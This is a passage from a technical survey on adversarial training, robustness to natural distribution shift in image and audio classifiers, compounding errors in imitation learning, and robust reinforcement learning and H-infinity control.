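### 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Of these models, 86 had an explicit robustness intervention, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 had much more training data than usual. Some conditions were synthetic, with noise, blur, simulated fog or PGD attacks. The natural ones used only unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, frames from videos, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes from unusual angles.

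Many interventions gave substantial effective robustness to synthetic changes. Very little of it carried over. Across the models with an intervention or extra data, effective robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for image corruptions the correlation was 0.24. These correlations are hard to interpret on their own, because almost every model lay near the trend on ImageNetV2 and there was little variation to predict. But that is bad news for the interventions too, since they were supposed to move models off the trend. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts. Robustness to a few single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, did predict robustness to some of the natural shifts better, yet models trained on those corruptions gained no substantial effective robustness there. (The collection had no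 DRO models, because nobody had released one for ImageNet.)

Videos were a partial exception. In two datasets, neighbouring frames look nearly the same to a person but can get different labels from a classifier. The test scores each model on its worst frame within ten frames of a chosen one, which is about as close as a natural shift comes to a small worst-case perturbation. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models among them averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. On the first dataset, ordinary models were more accurate even on the worst frames. Adversarial training therefore made models more stable under this shift, but on average not by enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

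### More data and more varied data

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small for the effort involved. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a model trained using 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so dataset size alone does not seem to be enough.

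Two further experiments support this. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32, and separately cut the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125. Accuracy changed in both cases, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. A random subset of ImageNet has the same sources and style as the whole, so variety in sources and style may be what helps. That is an inference from a handful of models, though. The experiments also only removed data, so size may still matter beyond some threshold larger than ImageNet.

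Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test images in six ways, from geometric masks to artistic renditions, and counted how often a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. This rate was 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tend to have larger training sets, so these are not separate effects. A version of DINOv2, a family of models trained without labels on a carefully selected set of images, had the lowest rate, at 10.3%. It did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as much data from the web.

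### How an adversary can reward spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. It can therefore do harm under natural shift beyond reducing clean accuracy. Many researchers had assumed that models are vulnerable to attack because they rely on spurious features, which would mean that training against attacks should reduce that reliance.

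Their analysis uses linear regression, where the model predicts y by θ·x. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by θ·δ. If the adversary must keep ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, the largest change it can cause is ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. It chooses the direction that adds to the existing error, so

max_δ (y − θ·(x + δ))² = (|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm ‖θ‖_q, where q depends on the attack. An ℓ₂ attack gives the ℓ₂ norm, and an ℓ∞ attack gives the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute weights.

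Suppose there are two features, a core feature that equals y exactly and a spurious feature that equals y plus a little noise. A model that uses only the core feature has weights (1, 0), and one that also uses the spurious feature might have weights (0.7, 0.3). The ℓ₂ norm is 1 for the first model and √(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.76 for the second. The ℓ₁ norm is 1 for both. The table gives expected squared errors when y is standard normal, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and ε is 0.5.

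| Weights | No attack | ℓ₂ attack | ℓ∞ attack | No attack, spurious feature now unrelated to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Ordinary training selects (1, 0), which is also the better of the two under ℓ∞ attack. Under ℓ₂ attack the mixed weights do better, even though the core feature alone predicts y perfectly. An ℓ₂ adversary has a single budget shared across all features, so a model that spreads its weight forces the adversary to spread its budget. An ℓ∞ adversary can move every feature by ε at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help. The last column shows how much worse the mixed weights do where the spurious feature no longer tracks y.

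Protection from this effect under ℓ∞ attack depends on the spurious feature's scale. If the feature is ten times as large, the model needs a weight of only 0.03 on it to make the same predictions. The ℓ₁ norm drops to 0.73, the error under ℓ∞ attack drops to 0.17, and the mixed weights again do better. For the X-ray classifier that responds to a hospital's marker, the marker's signal is so large compared with ε that the adversary can barely change it, so adversarial training would treat it as one of the most dependable features in the image.

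### Twenty networks and their use of backgrounds

To see whether real networks behave like this, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models, covering two architectures, each trained with ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ perturbations at five budgets. They chose five benchmarks, mostly to measure how much a model relies on an image's background.

One of them, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto new backgrounds, either from another image of the same class or from a random class. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a model relied on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ₂-trained models and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger drop than ordinary models. A ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ₂ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy this way, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. After the last layer of each network was retrained on Waterbirds, all ten ℓ₂-trained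 models and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap than ordinary models between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one.

Two more benchmarks mark which parts of an image belong to the object, so researchers can add noise to the object or to its surroundings and compare the effects on performance. Under ℓ₂ training, models became relatively more sensitive to noise in the surroundings as the perturbation budget grew. Under ℓ∞ training, this happened on the benchmark with ten broad classes but not on the one with 1,000 classes, possibly because backgrounds are less informative when there are so many classes to distinguish. These results are consistent with the linear model, which predicts a strong effect for ℓ₂ and a mixed one for ℓ∞.

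On the fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, adversarially trained models did worse relative to their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary models did. They showed no such deficit on ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur affect object and background alike. The ObjectNet comparison is less convincing than the others because it uses the ratio of the two accuracies. On the logit scale of Taori and colleagues, the same gap that lowers one model's accuracy from 75% to 35% lowers a weaker model's from 60% to 21%, so weaker models keep a smaller share of their accuracy even without adversarial training. This may explain part of the ObjectNet deficit. The tests with swapped backgrounds are more direct evidence.

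Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse. They added a faint red or green tint to CIFAR-10 images so that the tint predicted the class, trained networks on them with standard training, and attacked the networks on test images with the same tint. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack. A model can therefore become harder to attack by relying on a feature that will fail on other distributions, and high robust accuracy on the original distribution would not reveal this.

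### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features

The harm is not inevitable. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied linear classifiers on data with one core and one spurious feature. They varied how cleanly each feature separates the two classes and how biased the training data is, meaning the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. They trained a classifier on clean data, perturbed the data against it, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and tested both on data in which the spurious feature was useless for predicting the label.

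With ℓ∞ perturbations and moderate bias, the second classifier was often more accurate over a wide range of separations. With severe bias, it was more accurate only if the core feature separated the classes more cleanly than the spurious feature did. When the bias was severe and the spurious feature separated the classes more cleanly, both kinds of perturbation reduced accuracy.

A simple example suggests why separation matters. Suppose the two classes sit at ±2 on the core feature and ±1 on the spurious feature, and an ℓ∞ adversary moves every example 0.5 towards the other class on both. Where the spurious feature agrees with the label, the classes then sit at ±1.5 and ±0.5, so the core signal goes from twice as strong as the spurious one to three times as strong. An equal shift on every feature removes a larger fraction of a weak signal than of a strong one, so if the spurious signal is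 the stronger one, the same shift makes it more dominant.

Full adversarial training gave the same pattern as the two-stage procedure, but all the experiments used synthetic data with two features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to measure how separable the core and spurious features of real images are. A designer who knew which features were spurious could perhaps guess how separable they are, but would then have better options than an ℓ∞ adversary, such as group DRO.

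### Bird recordings

The clearest gain under a natural shift comes from bird sound classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings made by pointing a microphone at one bird. They tested them on continuous recordings from fixed field sensors, with wind, other noises and several species calling at once. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is how well a model ranks the clips containing each species above the rest.

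Adversarial training raised the average score over seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a network that compares sounds with learned examples of each species. The second network improved most, from 0.25 to 0.32, on a set with heavy background noise and overlapping calls, and did not improve on two others. Gains tended to be larger where the estimated shift was larger, but seven test sets are too few to establish this. Taori and colleagues call this kind of improvement positive relative robustness, and adversarially trained image models rarely had it.

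It is much less clear that the adversarial inputs caused the improvement. The method was a version of TRADES that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs, and the comparison switched both on or off together. Perturbing weights can improve generalisation on its own. Heinrich and colleagues also chose the budget, ε = 0.1, by testing five values on labelled field recordings from an eighth site, so they had some information about the kind of shift in the test data.

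The adversarially trained networks did better on field recordings but did not become robust to the kind of attack they had trained against. Training used single-step perturbations of size 0.1. Every model, regardless of training method, lost nearly all its performance under a ten-step attack on the classifier's output at half that size. Robustness to attack therefore cannot explain the gain on field recordings. The perturbations probably worked as a demanding form of data augmentation.

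### Larger and more realistic changes

If small pixel changes are the wrong set to train on, one remedy is to let the adversary make larger changes of a more suitable kind. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, started from the Wasserstein objective of Sinha and colleagues and changed the measure of distance. An image may change a great deal in its pixels as long as it stays close to the original in the network's last hidden layer, as in the later method of Jo and colleagues. The procedure alternates between two phases:

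1. Train the network for a while on the current dataset.
2. For each image in a sample, take gradient steps that raise the loss minus γ times the squared distance in the hidden layer. Add the resulting images to the dataset with their original labels.

After a few rounds, training continues on the enlarged dataset. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, the method keeps its altered images, so later rounds can start from them and move further away.

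Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from one source and tested on four others. Accuracy improved on photographs of house numbers, on computer-generated numbers and on digits with coloured backgrounds. It fell on USPS, another set of handwritten digits that closely resembles the training data. They suggest that preparing for distant domains reduces accuracy on near ones. If so, a designer who doesn't know how far away the next domain will be has no good way to set γ. To deal with this, they trained several networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the most confident one.

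They also trained networks to label every pixel in simulated street scenes from a single season, weather condition or time of day, then tested them in other places and conditions. The method usually helped, and always did when the training images showed only night scenes. This is fairly good evidence that an adversary can prepare a model for changes that nobody specified, as long as the set it searches contains changes of roughly the right kind.

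Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, went further and replaced the added perturbation x + δ with a model of natural variation G(x, δ). For example, G might turn a daytime photograph into a night-time one, with δ setting the details. The training objective keeps its minimax form:

min_θ E [max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(f_θ(G(x, δ)), y)]

If G has no known formula, a generative network can learn it from images in both conditions. To handle the maximum, one can draw several random values of δ and keep the worst, search for a bad δ by gradient steps, or skip the adversary and train on all the random draws. The table gives percentage accuracy in the new condition on house numbers and traffic signs.

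| Shift | Ordinary training | PGD training on pixels | One random draw | Worst of ten draws | Five draws, all kept | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 35.2 | 32.9 | 60.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 40.7 |
| House numbers, day to night | 33.3 | 30.6 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 63.2 | 19.3 |
| Traffic signs, low to high contrast | 67.0 | 69.5 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
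| Traffic signs, night to day | 65.0 | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 74.8 |

Training on G doubled accuracy in one case, while PGD training on pixels made little difference. The PGD budget of 0.3 is about ten times the usual one for colour photographs, so a smaller budget might have done better. Among the G-based methods, using an adversary improved accuracy very little. Keeping the worst of ten draws never beat a single random draw by more than 0.6 points, and gradient search was sometimes worse than ordinary training. Robey suggests that gradient search stays too close to where it starts, whereas random draws cover the whole range of variation.

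Such gains require knowledge of the shift. Learning to turn day into night requires images taken at night, which makes this method similar to domain adaptation. Some of this knowledge can be reused, however. A model of brightness learned on German traffic signs raised accuracy on darkened signs in a different dataset from 47.6% to 73.0%. The method also helped when the designer had foreseen the kind of change but not its severity. Networks trained with only light snow were up to 15 points more accurate in heavier snow than their competitors.

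### Which shifts resemble the perturbation set

If resisting an adversary gave a model generally better features, closer to those people use, it would matter less which changes the adversary can make. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two of the four disagree confidently. Each classifier matched participants' choices about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, since exactly one of two disagreeing models can match a person's choice between their two answers. The more informative result is that none of the four stood out. Another 17 robust models, not used to generate the images, agreed with participants 67.3%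 of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants.

The two kinds of robustness can also change differently within a single training run. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked 231 image models while adapting them to new tasks without adversarial training. Accuracy under attack rose, then fell (from about 25% to about 10% on one dataset), while accuracy on images in unfamiliar styles kept pace with ordinary accuracy.

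How closely a shift resembles the perturbation set therefore does matter. Neighbouring video frames come closest, because each frame differs slightly from the last and the change has little to do with the label. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, not perturbed versions of the old test images, and robustness to attacks did not predict performance on it. New backgrounds or a missing hospital marker are large changes concentrated in spurious features. They far exceed a small ε, and ℓ₂ adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to them.

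The size of a shift does not fully predict whether adversarial training helps. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, which differ from photographs by far more than the usual perturbation budgets. Taori and colleagues found that one model trained with PGD and a feature-denoising architecture had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on it and a relative robustness of +5.7. A painting keeps an object's outline but changes its fine texture, and adversarial training may discourage reliance on fine texture because small perturbations can disrupt it. If so, the model benefits because the attack and the painting disturb the same features, despite their difference in size.

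Training on perturbed images can fail to prepare a network for images that differ from them in only one respect. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images overlaid with coloured geometric masks. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes and arrangements, but not the same kind of mask in new colours.

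## Why researchers wanted robustness in sequential decisions

Researchers were already training reinforcement learning (RL) agents against adversaries in 2017. Most of the evidence on adversarial training and natural shift dates from 2020 or later, so it could not have guided them. They wanted robust agents for several other reasons, not all of which are reasons to train against a worst case.

### Simulators, scarce data and inherited weaknesses

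*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes a dilemma in training robots by trial and error. The robot makes many mistakes, so training in the real world is slow, expensive and dangerous. It therefore practises in only a few conditions and may fail when the friction or the weight of an object changes. A simulator supplies far more data, but its physics never quite matches the world's, a mismatch known as the reality gap, and policies often fail when engineers transfer them to a real robot.

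Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every way a simulator might be wrong, so they borrowed an idea from control theory and treated modelling errors as extra forces. If a floor has more friction than the simulator assumed, the robot experiences something like an additional push against its feet, opposite to the direction of motion. A policy that withstands any push from an adversary should therefore cope with unfamiliar floors too. This is a better argument than anyone had for using tiny pixel changes to represent the differences in images from a new hospital, because physics connects the perturbation to the change. But Pinto and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and it applies only to errors that forces can imitate, which excludes errors such as a camera mounted at a slightly different angle.

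The reality gap also motivates methods that don't use an adversary. *CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problems of limited training data and imperfect simulators by limiting what the agent observes. In one version, an agent in a maze sees only the cells around it, so it cannot overfit to the rest of the layout. Other researchers vary the simulator at random.

The vulnerability of image classifiers to adversarial examples was a further reason. Many agents read a screen or a camera image with the same kind of neural network, so they might share this vulnerability. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, confirmed that they do, using the fast gradient sign method on agents that play Atari games. This is a less pressing security concern than it looks because attackers can rarely edit what an agent sees, as Gleave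 (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*. Other drivers can influence a self-driving car's camera image, but they can't add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear.

Small errors in observations also occur without an attacker. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are slightly off. In this setting, the perturbation budget corresponds to the size of the sensor's errors, which its maker can often specify. However, real sensor errors are seldom the worst possible, and random noise reduced the accuracy of image classifiers far less than adversarial noise of the same size.

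### Training and testing on the same levels

In supervised learning, researchers test a model on data kept out of training. In RL, they commonly trained an agent on a game and reported its score on the same game, so the score didn't show how well the agent would do on levels it had never seen. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to measure this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle, which would kill it. A program generates as many levels as the experimenter wants, so some can be kept for testing. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with a small convolutional network and by agents with a deeper one.

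| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels would have looked almost perfect under the old practice, but it failed on a third of new levels. The small network still had a gap of nearly two points when trained on 16,000 levels.

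Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, much as in the Atari benchmark. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a random order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

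These results are strong evidence that RL agents overfit, but they are not evidence about distribution shift, because CoinRun's training and test levels come from the same generator. Standard remedies, none of which involved an adversary, reduced the gap between training and test performance. Training on more levels and using a deeper network helped, as did regularisation with dropout, a penalty on large weights, or coloured rectangles covering parts of the image. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these regularisation methods.

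Distribution shift occurs when an agent is tested on levels from a different source than its training levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that training on generated levels prevents overfitting to particular levels, but that agents can then overfit to the generator. According to Cobbe and colleagues, those agents' performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator produced their training levels.

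### Errors that change what comes next

A driver who steers slightly too far to the left sees the road from a new position, and may be less sure what to do there. In ordinary supervised learning, a model's predictions do not affect the inputs it receives next. Spam filters come closest to an exception, but there the inputs shift only if spammers react to the filter, whereas a driver's own steering changes what the driver sees, even on an empty road.

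The effect is easiest to analyse in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. The usual method, behaviour cloning, is plain supervised learning with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its errors can compound. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learned policy π disagrees with the expert π* at a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

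J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

A short argument gives this bound:

1. Start the learner and the expert in the same state and give them the same luck. They stay in identical states until their first disagreement.
2. The chances of disagreeing at each of the T steps add up to Tε, so the chance of any disagreement is at most Tε.
3. After a disagreement, the learner may pay up to 1 more than the expert at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

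Take an error chance of 0.001 per step and a task of 100 steps. If each error costs only its own step, as in classification, the expected cost is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Now suppose that the first error spoils every step from then on. Step t is spoiled unless the learner got all of the first t steps right, so the expected cost is

Σₜ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 4.9, for t from 1 to 100

This is almost 50 times as much, and the bound allows up to 10. About 90% of runs contain no error, and the remaining tenth lose about 51 steps each on average. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average number of lost steps in the first case, to 0.2, but nearly quadruples it in the second, to 18.8. The standard supervised check, a test on held-out demonstrations, would not distinguish the two cases, because accuracy would be 99.9% in both.

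*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in self-driving cars. A human driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so a learner that can see the previous action can use it to predict the current one extremely well. On the road, if the learner brakes once by mistake, that action leads it to brake again, and it keeps braking. The previous action is a spurious feature because it is reliable only while the expert is driving.

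The quadratic growth is a worst case. Spencer and colleagues found that behaviour cloning did very well on the common imitation learning benchmarks, because the networks could copy the expert almost exactly, so ε was close to zero. They recommend harder benchmarks, since engineers working on real vehicles keep reporting the problem.

Errors can also grow much faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies actions such as steering angles, where a learner is always slightly off. It proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. (An error that grows by 10% per step is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.) The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Doing nothing would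 keep both stable, but any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well makes one of them unstable. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing or acting at random led to larger errors than any learned policy at first, but smaller errors by the end. The best learned policies were those that committed to several actions at a time.

### Collecting data under the learner's own policy

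More demonstrations do not necessarily help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a policy to steer a kart around a racetrack that floats in space. Adding more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a Super Mario game, the learned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

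Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), gathers data where the learner actually goes:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run the learned policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that did best in validation.

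With one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess to help with the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%, a small gain that makes sense because the previous guess is only a small part of the input.

For a policy that errs at a fraction ε of the states it visits itself, the bound becomes

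J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger finds a policy that nearly meets this bound, given enough rounds and a class of policies that can fit the expert's answers. In the example with 100 steps, suppose the expert needs five steps to get back on course. Then u is 5 and the bound is 0.5 instead of 10. If a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as high as 100, and the bound is 10 again. DAgger can teach a learner to recover only where recovery is possible.

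It also needs an expert who can answer questions about thousands of unfamiliar states, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. An RL agent that learns from rewards does not need such an expert. It collects its own data, so it sees the consequences of its mistakes, at least in the environment where it trains.

### How sequential decisions differ from classification

The third premise in the case for worst-case training says that sequential decision problems face changes of the same kind as classifiers do. Zhu (2024), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, makes it easy to see where this could fail by treating classification as a special case of RL. The image is the state, the predicted label is the action and the loss takes the place of the reward. The only difference is in the transitions, because a classifier's next image comes from the same distribution whatever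 it answered. Several things change once actions do have consequences:

- There is no fixed dataset. Huang and colleagues note that the training algorithm, and even the random initial weights, affect which states an agent encounters. An adversary present during training therefore changes the data as well as the loss, and an agent that fails early in every attempt may never see the later parts of the task. Zhang and colleagues report that simply adding attacked states to the training data often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks.
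- No label marks the right action. To attack a policy, Huang and colleagues had to treat the action it already preferred as the right one, which is reasonable only if the policy plays well. Changing an action may also do little harm. The can-collecting robot gives up about one can if it waits once instead of searching, but searching at the wrong moment can leave it with an empty battery.
- The effects of perturbations accumulate. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss of return under attack by a constant times the largest change that the attack can make to the policy's action probabilities. For rewards between −1 and 1, this constant is 182 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 19,802 at 0.99. The agent looks about ten times as far ahead in the second case, and the constant is about a hundred times as large. These are upper limits, and actual losses may be far smaller.
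- The adversary has more to work with. It can alter what the agent perceives, as with a classifier, but Zhu also lists the true state, the action that the agent carries out and the reward from which it learns.
- A strong adversary can make the task impossible. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that one with enough force can always stop a robot from succeeding.

A minimax objective can't distinguish between policies when the adversary can make the task impossible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an adversary that designs mazes. The adversary does best by walling off the goal, after which every policy scores zero and the agent learns nothing. Classifiers have a similar problem when an f-divergence ball is so large that every model has a worst-case error of 100%. With images, though, a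 small ε usually leaves the true class unchanged, while a single block in a maze can cut off the only path.

Dennis and colleagues suggest rewarding the adversary for regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. This replaces Abraham Wald's maximin with Leonard Savage's minimax regret, both classical rules for decisions under ignorance.

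### Shift from outside and shift that the policy causes

The states that an agent meets depend on its policy π and on the transition probabilities P, so a change in either can shift their distribution. A change in P comes from outside, as when a battery ages or a robot moves from carpet to ice. (Faulty sensors are also an outside change, but they alter what the agent observes, not P.) Even if P stays the same, the distribution shifts when the agent follows a different policy from the one that produced the data. In an unchanged office, a designer who trained a model on the cautious can-collecting robot's records and used it to control the bold one would still face a large shift.

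Worst-case training addresses shift that comes from outside the policy, because the adversary in a robust MDP chooses the transition probabilities P. The robust objective also accounts for the policy's own influence, since it computes the expected return over the states that π reaches. But the learner can estimate that return only if it can run π, in a simulator or in the world. If it has only recordings of another agent, it faces the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, whatever set of transition probabilities the designer chooses.

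A reweighting adversary can cover the shift that the policy causes if the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner will reach, and no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert. An adversary that may multiply the weight of any recorded state by up to C can then reproduce the learner's distribution, so the learner's error rate on its own states is at most Cε. Spencer and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning's extra cost is then at most uTCε, which is 0.5 in the 100-step example with C = 5 and u = 1. They think many real problems meet this condition. On the floating racetrack, however, the expert never went near the edge, so no reweighting of the recorded laps can produce a state in which the kart is about to fall.

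Importance weighting, the usual correction for covariate shift, has a further difficulty here because the distribution in use depends on the policy that the designer is still training. To address this, Spencer and colleagues run each new policy in a simulator, measure which states it reaches, then reweight the old demonstrations and train again.

In practice, an outside change often triggers a further shift caused by the policy's own actions. Suppose a worn sensor doubles the chance of an error from 0.001 to 0.002 per step. If each error affects only the step where it occurs, the expected number of bad steps in 100 rises by 0.1. If the first error spoils that step and all later ones, the expected number rises by 4.6, from 4.9 to 9.5. A modest outside change can therefore do much more damage to an agent than to a classifier, which is a good reason to want robust agents but leaves open whether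 training against an adversary is the best way to get them.

An adversary that pushes a robot during training may help by taking it to states where it can practise recovering, a benefit unrelated to the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning largely avoids compounding errors if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. Random pushes might also provide this variety, so a fair test of an adversary has to include an agent trained with random pushes of similar strength.

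## Robust control and robust Markov decision processes

Engineers and operations researchers were planning for worst-case dynamics decades before researchers showed that altered images could fool deep networks. J. K. Satia and R. L. Lave studied MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973, as Iyengar notes in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002). Control theorists developed their version, H-infinity control, in the 1980s, according to the survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* by Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022). Much of the later work on agents facing altered dynamics comes from operations research and control theory, and it owes less to image classification than the shared term "adversarial" suggests.

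### H-infinity control

A controller is designed around a model of a physical system, and the model is never exact. H-infinity control treats the mismatch as a disturbance w, an extra input that pushes the system off course. Let z be the error that the controller should keep small, such as a pendulum's angle from the vertical. The controller chooses its own input u so that, starting from rest and whatever w does,

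∫ z(t)² dt ≤ Γ² ∫ w(t)² dt

The limit Γ is the most that the system may amplify a disturbance, and a smaller Γ means more robustness.

By the small gain theorem, this limit also protects against modelling errors. If the model is wrong, an error in the system's behaviour acts as a new disturbance, which causes a further error, and the loop repeats. Suppose the controller guarantees Γ = 2 and the modelling error turns any z into a disturbance at most 0.4 times as large. Each trip round the loop then multiplies the signal by at most 0.8, so it dies away. If the modelling error's factor is 0.6, the product can reach 1.2 and the guarantee is lost. The designer has to bound the size of the modelling error but doesn't have to describe it, which is about as close as any method comes to covering changes that nobody listed.

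The same problem can be written as a game:

min_u max_w ∫ (z(t)² − Γ² w(t)²) dt

Moos and colleagues compare robust control to a game against nature, in which the environment is the opponent. The disturbance can be any size, but a penalty of Γ² times its squared size lowers the opponent's objective. Sinha and colleagues later penalized changes to training examples in the same way.

A one-step version shows what the opponent does to the controller. The system is at x, the controller adds u, nature adds w, and the cost is (x + u + w)² + u² − Γ²w². Nature's best reply is w = (x + u)/(Γ² − 1). Substituting this and minimising over u gives

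u = −kx/(1 + k), with k = Γ²/(Γ² − 1)

With no disturbance (Γ infinite), the controller cancels half of x. It cancels two thirds when Γ² = 2 and five sixths when Γ² = 1.25. Preparing for stronger disturbances requires stronger corrections, which take more control effort. Below Γ = 1, the cost added by a growing disturbance outgrows the penalty on it, and no controller can keep the worst-case cost finite.

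### Learning against a disturber

Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* brought this game into RL in 2000. They were concerned about the gap between models and real equipment. They thought random noise represented modelling errors poorly, because the disturbances such errors cause can be strongly correlated.

Their system has three learning parts. An actor chooses the control input, a disturber chooses the push, and a critic estimates the value of each state. Training repeats four steps:

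1. The actor and the disturber each act, with some random variation for exploration.
2. The agent receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus of Γ²w² for withstanding the push.
3. The critic compares the result with its prediction.
4. If the result was better than predicted, the actor moves towards the variation it has just tried and the disturber moves away from its own. If it was worse, both do the opposite.

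Because of the bonus, a large push is worthwhile for the disturber only if it does more damage than it costs.

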